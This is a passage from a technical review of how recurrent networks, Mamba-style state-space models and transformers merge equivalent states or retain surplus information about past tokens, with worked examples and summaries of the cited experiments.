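where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C depends on the architecture. If G is 0.1, one more token in the shorter string makes the right-hand side ten times larger, although it also roughly halves the number of continuations that fit within ten digits. Longer strings should therefore merge before shorter ones, and merging should require enough data and small enough initial weights. The experiments showed both patterns. As the amount of data grew or the initial weights shrank, accuracy on strings of 100 digits jumped from chance to perfect.

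This basic model doesn't explain why the tree appears first, because equivalent states in it only move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the tree to differences in learning speed. The network applies its update more times to a longer string, so that string's vector changes faster, and two vectors moving at different speeds can drift apart before they merge. In the trained networks, this was more common for pairs of strings with very different lengths.

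The theory is deliberately simple. It treats the vectors and output functions as free to move independently, whereas a real network computes them all with shared weights. It also considers only pairs that are close together. But its predictions also held for tanh units and for tasks based on random automata with up to seven states.

### The states that remain

The final automaton still had far more than two states, but a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two, so the rest were redundant. Short strings often failed to merge, as the theory predicts. Some longer ones also failed to merge, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough.

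The 2,046 training strings form about 1.05 million pairs with the same parity, so if the 103,460 merged pairs come from a single network, only about a tenth of the possible mergers took place. Generalising to longer strings requires a finite automaton, but the automaton doesn't have to be minimal.

Van Rossem and Saxe counted two vectors as merged if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the vectors. They also checked that the average distance between vectors never fell during training, so the mergers weren't a result of the whole space shrinking. But a gap smaller than this tolerance could still hold information about the past. In a tanh network, at least, almost no two strings would reach exactly the same vector in exact arithmetic. The success on 10,000-digit strings suggests that the remaining gaps were harmless, since an error that grew at every step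 would eventually have changed the answer.

In several settings studied in *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), training a small piecewise-linear recurrent model directly also rarely produced a minimal one. In these models, a few ReLU units divide the state space into regions, and a minimal model has as few regions as the task allows. Training a larger model, merging its regions and then retraining it worked better. Making the state barely large enough is therefore not a reliable way to get a minimal representation, because training becomes harder near that limit.

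### Merging after the last mistake

Networks can keep merging states long after they stop making errors. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, trained recurrent networks with 100 tanh units on seven simple formal languages. One of these contains the strings in which a and b both occur an even number of times. The networks had to predict after every letter whether the string so far belonged to the language, and they reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

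To extract an automaton, Merrill and Tsilivis built a tree from a small sample of strings. They merged two of its states if the network gave the same output for both and the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.99. For six of the seven languages, the number of states after merging tended to fall over the next 20 or so training passes, with some sharp temporary rises, even though accuracy could not improve further.

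They tentatively suggest that growing weights cause this by pushing tanh units towards −1 or 1, which leaves fewer distinct vectors. Saxe and colleagues traced the apparent compression in tanh networks to the same effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because van Rossem and Saxe saw merging with ReLU units, which have no upper limit.

Here too, the number of states at any moment depends partly on the similarity threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.99 allows an angle of about 8 degrees between two vectors. For one language, this threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states. Lowering it to 0.6 gave an almost minimal one, but at 0.5 the method merged too many states and the automaton accepted only the empty string. The falling counts still show that equivalent states moved closer together.

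### The comparison with a transformer

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer, which they trained to subtract modulo 96. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. The value matrix showed a weaker effect, while the key matrix and the hidden layer showed none.

This would be expected if transformers learn to apply the same lookup to many inputs without merging the results. But the measurement depends heavily on the threshold for counting two vectors as one, which was set at 1.25 times the largest distance between any two vectors at the start of training. At every stage of training, a much larger threshold counted all inputs as the same state, and a much smaller one counted every input as different. If the hidden vectors also spread out as the network learned, the vectors for equivalent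 inputs could have moved closer together relative to the others and still have been farther apart than the threshold. Zhao and colleagues measured relative distances and did find that a transformer's final vectors clustered by answer.

The tasks differ as well. Parity requires a network to carry a state through strings of any length, and merging lets it handle lengths it has never seen. A subtraction problem has two numbers and one answer, so the transformer did not have to carry a state forward or generalise to longer inputs.

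## What do state-space and hybrid models keep?

The recurrent networks that merged equivalent strings had only 100 units each. State-space language models are also recurrent, but they carry hundreds of thousands of numbers or more from token to token and update them with a linear map. A larger state can hold more surplus information, and for some processes a linear update makes surplus unavoidable.

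### From fixed to selective updates

A basic state-space layer has a state h, an input x and an output y that satisfy

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t) and y(t) = C h(t).

In early models of this kind, A, B and C are the same for every token, so all tokens fade at the same rate whether or not they matter. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 1/2 and B = 1. After the inputs 1 0 1 1, it equals 1 + 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8 = 1.625. In binary this is 1.101, whose digits are the input in reverse order. The layer therefore stores the whole history until rounding removes the oldest digits. On the even process, it would keep tokens from before the last 0 because it cannot clear its state when a 0 arrives.

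Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, their layer becomes

h(t) = (1 − g) h(t−1) + g x(t),

where the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. A gate near 1 replaces the old state with the new input, and a gate near 0 ignores the input and preserves the state. In the full model, B and C also depend on the token, so the layer can choose what to write and what to read out.

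"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" tests selective updates on a copying task in which the tokens to remember appear at random positions among filler tokens. One architecture scored 18.3% with fixed updates and 97.0% with selective updates, and the full Mamba model scored 99.8%. A high score shows that the model retained the important tokens despite the filler, but the state could still contain some trace of the filler.

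Gu and Dao see sequence modelling as compressing the context into a small state. Recurrent models are efficient because they compress the context, but their effectiveness is limited by how well they do so. Gu and Dao write that attention "explicitly does not compress context at all", which makes it effective but inefficient.

A selective layer can at least clear its state when the even process emits a 0. Suppose a 0 sets the state to 0 and each 1 moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. After runs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 ones, the state is 0, 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. The state keeps almost nothing from before the last 0, but it still encodes the run length, which carries 2 bits of surplus information.

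A first Mamba layer can't track the parity of a bit string by storing only the parity. If its state took just two values, one for each parity, reading a 1 would have to swap them. But the update multiplies the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a constant, so the lower value stays lower. A factor of −1 could swap two opposite values, but Mamba doesn't allow it. Each coordinate of the state is updated separately, so the same limit applies to all of them. Mamba's input also includes the previous few tokens, but this doesn't help once a run of 1s is longer than that. The layer therefore has to keep a finer statistic, such as the run length, from which a later nonlinear step can compute the parity.

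### When the state has room to spare

The smallest Mamba language model has 130 million parameters and 24 layers, each with a state of 1,536 × 16 numbers. That makes 589,824 numbers, or about 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. With an efficient code, this would be enough to store the entire history of an even process up to about 14 million tokens long.

When a process needs much less memory than the state can hold, the architecture doesn't force the model to discard the extra information. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this, by studying whether Mamba-2 learns to forget. At each step, a Mamba-2 head multiplies its old state by a retention factor between 0 and 1, so the product of these factors shows how strongly the head still holds the first token. In one layer of a model trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, three of the first eight heads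 still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength at the end of the sequence.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 370 million parameters on sequences of 512 tokens and tested its recall during training by hiding a five-digit number in a longer text. Early in training, the model could still recall recent numbers in texts longer than 512 tokens. Later, its recall improved within 512 tokens but got worse beyond them. The model had learned to retain more, and longer texts overloaded its state.

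They then varied the state size and the training length. Models learned to forget only when the training sequences were longer than a threshold, which grew in proportion to the state size. They conclude that a model learns to forget only once its context contains more information than its state can hold.

Artificial forgetting also helped. Multiplying every retention factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75, with no further training, reduced the damage on long texts but made predictions on short ones worse. Over 8,000 tokens, the 0.9999 multiplier alone reduces the first token's strength to 45% of what it would otherwise be.

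This is good evidence that spare capacity removes the pressure to forget, but it doesn't measure surplus information. The start of a document may help predict its 8,000th token, and the improved recall within 512 tokens suggests that some of what the model retained was useful. The test for forgetting was also indirect, since a model was considered to have learned to forget if its loss stayed below a limit on million-token texts.

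Whether the gate learns to exclude irrelevant tokens depends on the task, even in a simple model. Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, studied a simplified one-layer Mamba that classifies sequences containing relevant and irrelevant tokens. The gate starts at one half for every token. When the label depends on which of two relevant tokens is more common, training opens the gate for relevant tokens but hardly changes it for irrelevant ones, which should therefore still enter the state at about half strength. When the label depends on which pair of matching tokens is closer together, training closes the gate to irrelevant tokens.

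### When the state is too small

If prediction needs more memory than the state can hold, the model has to merge some pasts that lead to different futures. The best possible summary is then coarser than the causal states. A trained model may do worse, losing useful information while keeping useless information, as it would on the even process if it stored only the run length modulo 3.

Copying is the simplest case. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) describes a task in which a model reads L random letters and a copy marker, then has to repeat the letters. At the marker, the correct output depends on every letter, so the full string is the causal state and contains no surplus information.

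Their bound follows from counting. After the marker, a model with a fixed-size state produces its output from the state alone, so it can't produce more different outputs than it has states. With D possible letters there are Dᴸ equally likely strings, so the probability of a correct copy is at most

(number of states) / Dᴸ.

Each letter from a 26-letter alphabet takes about 4.7 bits to store. A 1,024-bit state is just large enough for 217 letters, so a model with that state must fail to copy more than 97% of 219-letter strings. A transformer's cache grows with the string, and Jelassi and colleagues show that the cache can be close to the minimum size needed for copying.

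Natural language probably has a milder version of the same problem. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) estimated the mutual information between the two halves of a passage by measuring how much better a large language model predicts the second half when it has seen the first. In books and Wikipedia articles, this information grew as a power of the passage's length, Lᵝ, over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of β range from about 0.5 to 0.95, so making a passage four times as long multiplies the mutual information between its halves by about 2 to 3.7. For the even process, the mutual information levels off at 0.918 bits.

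A model's state limits how much of this information it can use. The second half of its output depends on the first half only through the state and the current token, so the mutual information between the halves can't exceed the joint entropy of the state and that token. The entropy of the state is at most a constant times the number of values in it. To match the mutual information in text, the state must therefore grow at least as fast as Lᵝ. A transformer's cache grows in proportion to L, which is fast enough, but a state of fixed size eventually becomes too small. If the power law held at all lengths, the statistical complexity of text would be infinite, and the uniqueness theorem's condition of equal entropies would no longer rule out surplus.

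In experiments on books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted about equally well near the start of a 4,096-token passage, but GPT-2 predicted better later. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters predicted worse than a Mamba model with 790 million at first, but caught up by the end.

These results fit the theory, but the theoretical limit can't explain them, because none of these tasks comes close to filling the state. The table compares the information each task could require with the 9.4 million bits in the smallest Mamba model. (The text figures assume a vocabulary of 50,000 and no compression.)

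| What the model might have to remember | Bits | Share of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Causal state of the even process | 0.918 | 1 part in 10 million |
| A random string of 300 letters | 1,410 | 0.015% |
| 256 tokens of text | at most 4,000 | 0.04% |
| First half of a 4,096-token passage | at most 32,000 | 0.3% |

Jelassi and colleagues found the same kind of gap. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed, even though a Mamba model of the same size could easily hold 300 letters. Mamba models trained on strings of up to 50 letters fell to zero accuracy on strings only slightly longer.

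Interference is part of the reason a Mamba-2 head's usable memory can be much smaller than its total number of bits. The head stores each token's content along a direction that works as a label, and reads the content back using the same direction. If two labels are not perpendicular, reading one also returns some of the other's content. A head with 128 label dimensions has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular labels, however precisely it stores each number.

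### Retrieval that fails before the state is full

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, on a task that needs very little memory. The prompt gives a name and then a phone book, and the model has to return that person's number. It can ignore all the other entries, so once it has found the right entry it needs to keep only ten digits, or about 33 bits. The larger model's state contains about 59 million numbers.

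Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. The word added no information, because the name at the start of the prompt already determined the entry, but it marked the entry as relevant just before the model read it.

To test whether the gates were responsible, Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values for the ten digits when the entry was marked with the extra word, then used them in a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Increasing the gate values for the ten digits made retrieval nearly perfect, and reducing them made it fail almost every time.

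The gates seem to act before the model has identified what matters. Each layer computes its gates from the current token's vector in that layer. A linear probe on these vectors could reliably tell the target from other entries after one or two layers in marked phone books, but only after nearly ten in unmarked ones. The gates reflected the difference several layers later still. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for retrieval had already updated their states.

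This gives a reason for surplus other than spare capacity. A layer that can't yet distinguish a useful token from a useless one has to write both or neither. The experiment doesn't show how much of the other entries remained in the state, because the probes tested only for information about the target. The models had also learned from general text, where a later question might be about any entry, so storing several isn't necessarily a mistake.

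### Reading old text from the state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to recover a model's input from its final state. They froze a pretrained Mamba model, passed its final state to a second Mamba, and trained the second one to write out the original text. They scored the overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100. For the 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better on long texts.

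So much of the exact wording survives in Mamba's state. Badger's decoder recovered only 5% of 512 tokens from a transformer, but it used only the final vector, whereas Mamba's state covers every layer. The closer counterpart to that state is the transformer's set of vectors at all positions, from which Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed short prompts without error.

Reconstructions were least accurate for numbers. In news text, reconstructions from the smallest model left out 50.8% of the numbers, and those from a model with 1.4 billion parameters left out 22.7%. For 256 random number tokens, the smallest model scored just 0.5. Hossain and colleagues link this to how rarely any particular number appears in the training data.

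The decoder is a language model, so it can guess a predictable word that the state has lost, but not a random number. Texts that were harder for Mamba to predict also had more omissions, as one would expect if the decoder was filling gaps. The scores therefore overstate how much ordinary wording the state retains, and they may exaggerate the difference between words and numbers. A poor decoder could also miss information that the state does retain, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

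One of their tests resembles tracking the run length in the even process. They fed the model a single token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The reconstruction nearly always contained the right token, but typically repeated it the right number of times only when that number was 4. For longer runs, the decoder usually kept generating tokens until it reached its 300-token limit. Either the state had lost the count, or the decoder, which was trained on ordinary text, had never learned to read it.

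The state can also be read without a trained decoder. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) calculated how a small change to the state affects the final residual stream on average, and used this to translate states into ranked lists of words. They gave models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier ones appeared in the top five at any layer. The average was 7.5 for Mamba, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. It was 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer, but this measurement excluded Pythia's cache.

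The recurrent state can also hold a word that the current residual stream doesn't show. In one example, Mamba-2 was given a prompt about what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the end. This is what one would expect if the recurrent state carries information forward and the residual stream handles the current token.

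### Similar vectors and merged states

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) seems to show extreme compression in the smallest Mamba model. Wagh and Singh took the model's final state after it read a sentence and averaged the 16 numbers in each channel. The resulting vectors for unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A classifier trained on these vectors to detect ungrammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier's input was effectively constant.

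But their own results contradict this. A classifier using the same kind of vector identified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy. A constant input would have given about 50%, because positive and negative reviews are about equally common in the test set.

A large component shared by all the vectors can produce both results. The vectors (100, 0.7) and (100, −0.7) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, yet their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting the average vector would make the difference obvious. Merrill and Tsilivis's similarity threshold of 0.99 could merge sentences with quite different futures if it were applied to Mamba's raw states.

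Clusters can mislead in a similar way, because the variation within them may be needed for prediction. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that a Mamba model's final-layer vectors formed five clusters, one for each hidden state of the process that generated its data. The variation within each cluster reflected how uncertain an observer should be about the hidden state. That uncertainty affects the forecast, so a network that collapsed each cluster to a point would predict less well.

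A comparison of concepts in the two architectures also provides little evidence about memory. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) broke down the residual streams of a small Mamba model and a small Pythia model into thousands of features, each active on some tokens and not others. They matched each Mamba feature with the most similar Pythia feature and counted the pair as aligned if their overlap reached 0.35, where 1 means that both are active on exactly the same tokens. By this measure, 99.98% of the Mamba features were aligned, but the best match had an overlap of only 0.41. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have an overlap of 0.33 by chance, so the percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison against chance. The study also didn't examine the recurrent state.

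### What attention layers change in a hybrid

Hybrid models such as Jamba and Zamba combine state-space layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Yarden and colleagues explain that the attention layers give the model precise access to individual earlier tokens, which a fixed-size state provides poorly. Wang and Reid describe NVIDIA's recent Nemotron 3.5 as a combination of Mamba-2 layers, attention layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of their parameters.

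In a hybrid model, later predictions can draw on both the recurrent states and the cache, so the two only have to be sufficient together. On the even process, the loss is the same whether attention finds the last 0 and the state stores nothing, or the state tracks the run of 1s and attention does nothing.

Even one full attention layer gives the model a memory that grows with the text. In the small two-layer transformer described earlier, the cache grows by 4,096 bits per token. If a state-space layer replaced one of the attention layers, the cache would still grow by 2,048 bits per token. This growth meets the condition in *L²M*, but it also leaves room for the full history, including information that prediction doesn't need. Adding attention may therefore let the recurrent state store less about old tokens while the model as a whole keeps more of them.

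The word-list experiment provides no real evidence that attention changed what the recurrent layers store. Wang and Reid recovered 3.1 earlier words from Nemotron's state and 6.7 from Mamba-2's, which fits the idea of relief, but they read only 23 layers of Nemotron and 63 of Mamba-2. When they read 23 layers of Mamba-2, they also recovered 3.1 words. The models also differ in size and training data.

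None of these studies directly measures surplus information in a state-space model, because none tests what a decoder can recover once it already knows the causal state. A proposed state-space version of the coin experiment would do this. Running it on a pure state-space model and a hybrid with the same state size would also test whether attention relieves the recurrent state of storing old tokens. If it does, the coin should be harder to read from the hybrid's recurrent state than from the pure model's, even while it still matters for prediction, and it should remain readable in the hybrid's cache long after it stops mattering.

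## Can training add the missing pressure?

The next-token loss doesn't penalise a transformer for carrying old information that no prediction uses. Two recent methods train the model to make further predictions from the final vector. Other designs keep the usual loss but restrict what attention can read. A state can meet all these requirements and still hold the whole past, although the designers describe the resulting states as compact.

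### Predicting a sequence from both ends

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has a forward encoder, which turns the beginning of a sequence into a vector f, and a backward encoder, which turns an ending of the same sequence into a vector b. The model uses f and b together to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the ending. Training minimises the sum of the two cross-entropy losses over all pairs of beginnings and endings, including empty endings.

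If both predictions are always correct, f is sufficient for the whole future. The proof has the model generate the future backwards. With an empty ending, the model predicts the last token from f alone. The backward encoder then reads that token, the model predicts the one before it, and so on back to the present. The past enters only through f, so f must hold all the information the past contains about the future.

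For the strings ACA and BCB, the Belief State Transformer must predict the last letter from its vector after the first letter. It therefore needs different vectors after A and B, whereas a perfect next-token predictor can use the same vector for both because C comes next either way.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on star graphs, in which several arms lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the edges and names the centre and the end of one arm, and the model has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, since every later node has a single way forward. An ordinary transformer soon learns to guess the first step and follow that arm, so with five arms it succeeds a fifth of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that once the model has perfected this shortcut, finding the right first step is at least as hard as learning parity over many inputs, which is notoriously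 difficult for gradient descent. The Belief State Transformer solved all three graph shapes tested. Without the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction, it could only guess the first step.

The method takes a lot of compute because a sequence of 256 tokens has about 33,000 pairs of beginnings and endings. On children's stories, the original version trained at about a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary transformer and predicted the next token less well (a loss of 1.013 versus 0.929). A later version uses 2% of the pairs and gives most of the weight to ordinary next-token prediction. It reached a loss of 0.926 at about a quarter of the ordinary speed.

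### Predicting the next hidden vector

Next-Latent Prediction, from Teoh and colleagues, is cheaper. It adds a small dynamics network to an ordinary transformer during training. From the current final vector h(t) and the next token x(t+1), this network predicts the next final vector:

predicted h(t+1) = h(t) + F(h(t), x(t+1)),

where F is a feedforward network with three layers. The training loss is

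next-token loss + λ₁ × (distance between the predicted and actual h(t+1)) + λ₂ × (divergence between the token forecasts that the two vectors give).

The distance grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, and the divergence is Kullback–Leibler. The dynamics network can also predict several steps ahead by running on its own output. The transformer doesn't need the dynamics network after training.

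By the theorem, the final vector is sufficient for the whole future if it gives the correct next-token probabilities and, together with the next token, determines the next final vector. The proof works back from the end of the sequence, where the final vector only has to predict one token. At each earlier position, the vector gives the correct probabilities for the next token and, together with that token, determines the next vector, which is already known to be sufficient. Shalizi and Shalizi's rule for recurrent states has the same two conditions, and Next-Latent Prediction applies them to a transformer.

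In the perfect predictor for ACA and BCB, the vector is (−1, 1) after both A and B. The next token is C both times, but the next vectors are (1, −1) and (1, 1). No function of (−1, 1) and C can return both. The best single guess is (1, 0), which is wrong by 1 either way, so the added loss favours separating the vectors for A and B.

### A full history passes the same tests

Neither theorem limits how much extra information the vector can hold. An encoding of the entire history satisfies both of Next-Latent Prediction's conditions, because the history determines the next-token probabilities, and appending the next token to it gives the next history.

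This doesn't even require complicated dynamics. For the even process, suppose the final vector contains the parity p (0 for even, 1 for odd) and a number c that stores the past tokens as a binary fraction. Once a 0 has appeared, both follow simple rules for each new token x:

new p = x − p and new c = (c + x)/2.

The dynamics network can predict both numbers perfectly, so the added loss is zero. In exact arithmetic, c holds about 66.7 bits of surplus information after 100 tokens. The update for c is linear, like the parity update, so a preference for simple dynamics wouldn't remove c.

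Any compression must therefore come from limits on the dynamics network, the form of the loss or the optimiser. In the experiments, the network's hidden layers were always at least as wide as the final vector, and four times as wide for the taxi routes, so the network was not a narrow bottleneck. Teoh and colleagues note that they did not study the effect of this width. The update also adds a correction to h(t), so an old coin flip carries over unless the network learns to subtract it.

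The distance term penalises surplus that the network can't predict. Suppose the final vector holds the parity and the token three places back. This pair and the next token don't always determine the next pair. Training could remove the error by dropping the old token, or by also storing the tokens in between, which would raise the surplus from 0.92 to 2.67 bits. Teoh and colleagues treat the actual next vector as a fixed target, so the gradient from this term makes the earlier vector more informative rather than making the later one easier to predict. This favours storing more, but the same weights produce both vectors, so the overall effect is uncertain. The penalty is also tiny for small traces, since an unpredictable coordinate that varies by ±0.01 adds at most 0.00005 to the distance.

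Probes of the Belief State Transformer suggest that it keeps surplus information. After the prompt for a star graph, the rest of the sequence is the correct path, so the nodes in the other arms are not needed to predict it. Hu and colleagues found that the forward vector still held more information about the graph description than an ordinary transformer's did. They note that a complete description is sufficient but not necessary for predicting the path. For a graph with two arms of four nodes each and 50 possible labels, the unused arm accounts for up to about 22 bits.

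Both methods also act on the final vector, which later positions never read. Even if that vector became minimal, the key-value cache could still hold the full history.

### Compression on the taxi routes

The main evidence for compactness comes from the random-walk taxi routes of Vafa and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers with 48 layers and vectors of 384 numbers on 4.7 billion tokens, in six passes through the data. They compared Next-Latent Prediction with ordinary training, with multi-token prediction, which forecasts each of the next few tokens separately, and with joint multi-token prediction, which forecasts them together. In the detour test, they replaced 75% of the model's turns with random legal ones.

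| Training objective | Sequence compression | Effective rank | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 57.7 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 215.8 | 97.1% | 87% |
| Next-Latent Prediction | 0.71 | 52.7 | 98.7% | 95% |

Next-Latent Prediction had the best score on every measure, and its effective rank was a third of that from ordinary training. But multi-token prediction nearly matched it on rank and matched it on detours, without a theorem guaranteeing sufficiency. Joint multi-token prediction has such a theorem, for processes in which the probabilities of the next few tokens determine those of the whole future, yet it produced the least compact vectors. Across these four models, having a sufficiency guarantee did not predict compactness.

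The improvement in sequence compression was only 0.06. Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model scored 0.50, so greater depth and longer training may have mattered more than the new objective, although the two studies tested different routes. Teoh and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between training runs. They also had to take the vectors from different places in the networks, and effective rank measures dimensions rather than bits. The large drop in rank is therefore only weak evidence that the network discarded information, though it is good evidence that the objective changed the geometry of the vectors.

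A later paper offers a possible reason for the similarity between the two methods. In Teoh (2026), *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, the gradient of multi-token prediction splits into two parts. Let p be an early forecast of some token, q the model's own forecast once it has read everything before that token, and x the token that actually occurs (written as a vector with a single 1). The gradient is proportional to

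p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

The first part pulls the early forecast towards the later one, much like the divergence term in Next-Latent Prediction, except that Next-Latent Prediction's network also receives the tokens in between. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 among the models trained with multi-token prediction. If the taxi result also holds for text, some large models may already have more compact final vectors than next-token training alone would produce.

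### Planning problems and ordinary text

Next-Latent Prediction solved nearly all star graphs of three shapes, while the Belief State Transformer began to fail on the largest. This version of the task, with 100 node labels and a fixed set of 200,000 training examples, was harder than the one Hu and colleagues had used.

In Countdown, a model must combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model solved 33.1% of the problems with ordinary training, 42.3% with the Belief State Transformer, and 54.8% with Next-Latent Prediction one step ahead. Predicting eight steps ahead raised the last figure to 58.7%, slightly above the 57.3% for multi-token prediction. In the one-step version, the distance term alone gave 50.7% and the divergence term alone 38.2%, so predicting the vector itself accounted for most of the gain.

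These tasks reward a model for working out the future early. The results support the claim that the vectors become closer to sufficient. So do the probes on children's stories, where Next-Latent Prediction gave the best forecasts of tokens up to 20 places ahead. None of these experiments tests whether the vectors also lose unneeded information.

On ordinary text, the benefit was small. Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity rose from 10.52 to 10.83 with one-step prediction and 10.88 with two-step prediction, an increase in loss of 0.04 to 0.05 bits per token. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks went from 58.82% to 58.79% and 59.21%, respectively. The dynamics network could also draft several tokens for the main model to check at once, which made generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

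The method may help more when data are scarce. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) used it to train models on 10 million words. In matched comparisons, the method raised accuracy on a grammar test by 0.83 percentage points, while a change to the attention mechanism added about 2.5. The models' predictions also explained more of the variation in human reading times. With 100 million words, the grammar scores differed more between runs of the same method than between methods. Brasoveanu and colleagues did not measure compression, so the gains could come simply from a richer training signal.

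### Restricting what attention can read

A short attention window removes old tokens whether or not they matter. For the even process, a predictor limited to the last 10 tokens loses about 0.008 bits per token, because one window in 32 contains only 1s. With 20 tokens, the loss falls to about 0.0002 bits. But the 20 tokens still contain about 13 bits of surplus, and the window does not penalize the model for keeping them.

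In *Attention and Compression Is All You Need for Controllably Efficient Language Models*, Prakash, Puli and Ranganath (2025) divide a text into chunks and use one network to summarize each chunk as a single vector. A second network predicts the next token. It can read earlier tokens in the current chunk but only the summaries of previous chunks. Both networks learn from the ordinary next-token loss, so the summaries have to hold whatever later predictions will use.

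Prakash and colleagues trained one model, the Compress and Attend Transformer, to work with several chunk sizes. They tested it on two tasks that require finding facts in long documents, and on retrieving a 32-token random string from a text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Average on document tasks | Random strings retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 32.0% | 19.8% |
| Chunks of 4 tokens | 47.1% | 46.5% |
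| Chunks of 8 tokens | 36.5% | 47.3% |
| Chunks of 16 tokens | 21.5% | 3.8% |
| Chunks of 32 tokens | 8.2% | 0% |

The good results with small chunks don't show that compression improves recall, because the new model has about a billion parameters and the ordinary transformer about 300 million. The decline with larger chunks is more informative, since all four rows come from the same model. The model has to summarise each chunk before it receives the question that determines which details are needed.

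A summary could in principle store its chunk exactly, so storage capacity doesn't explain the decline. Each summary has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each, whereas 32 tokens from this vocabulary take at most about 500 bits. The model had not learned to store chunks exactly in a form the second network could use, and Prakash and colleagues found that further training helped. The summaries can therefore lose tokens that matter while still having room for surplus information, and the number of summaries keeps growing with the text.

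A stricter design passes the whole past through one memory of fixed size. Kumar and Isola (2026), in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, train a transformer to write this memory and a second transformer to predict the future from it without seeing the past. A recurrent network learns to update the memory one token at a time. They describe the memory as keeping only what prediction needs, but their loss includes a term that spreads memories out so that they don't all become the same:

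log of the average of exp(−2 × squared distance between two memories).

The average covers pairs of positions in a sequence, including positions in the same causal state. Two identical memories contribute 1, and two memories a distance of 1 apart contribute 0.135. This term therefore rewards separating equivalent pasts, which creates surplus. The method outperformed standard training of recurrent networks on all five synthetic tasks but did not solve the one that required looking up many stored associations.

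Adding memory without restricting attention may not help. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) describes a transformer with extra memory cells it could freely use to track its position in a maze. On one type of maze, its accuracy on new examples was 0.886, compared with 0.951 for the ordinary transformer. The extra memory made it easier to fit the training data but did not produce a better state.

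The Belief State Transformer and Next-Latent Prediction don't lose the raw tokens, because attention can still read the cache. But they require the final vector to hold everything that any later prediction might need, including details that an ordinary transformer could leave in the cache. This requirement may partly explain why perplexity rose on ordinary text.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

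A study of planetary motion seems to show that a shorter context leads a transformer to a simpler explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a transformer trained on orbits predicted them accurately, but its behaviour implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data rather than one law for all of it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the way the earlier model divided space into thousands of unrelated tokens. They trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the models could see. They then used linear probes to look for the gravitational force, as in Newton's account, and for the size and shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's.

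| Positions the model can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The context length changed which quantities were easiest to read from the network, but this isn't evidence of compression. A planet's position and velocity take four numbers, and so do the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse plus its place on it. When the strength of gravity is fixed, as it was here, each description determines the other, so both are minimal. The force depends only on the current position, which every model receives as input, so the probes measured how conveniently the networks represented the force.

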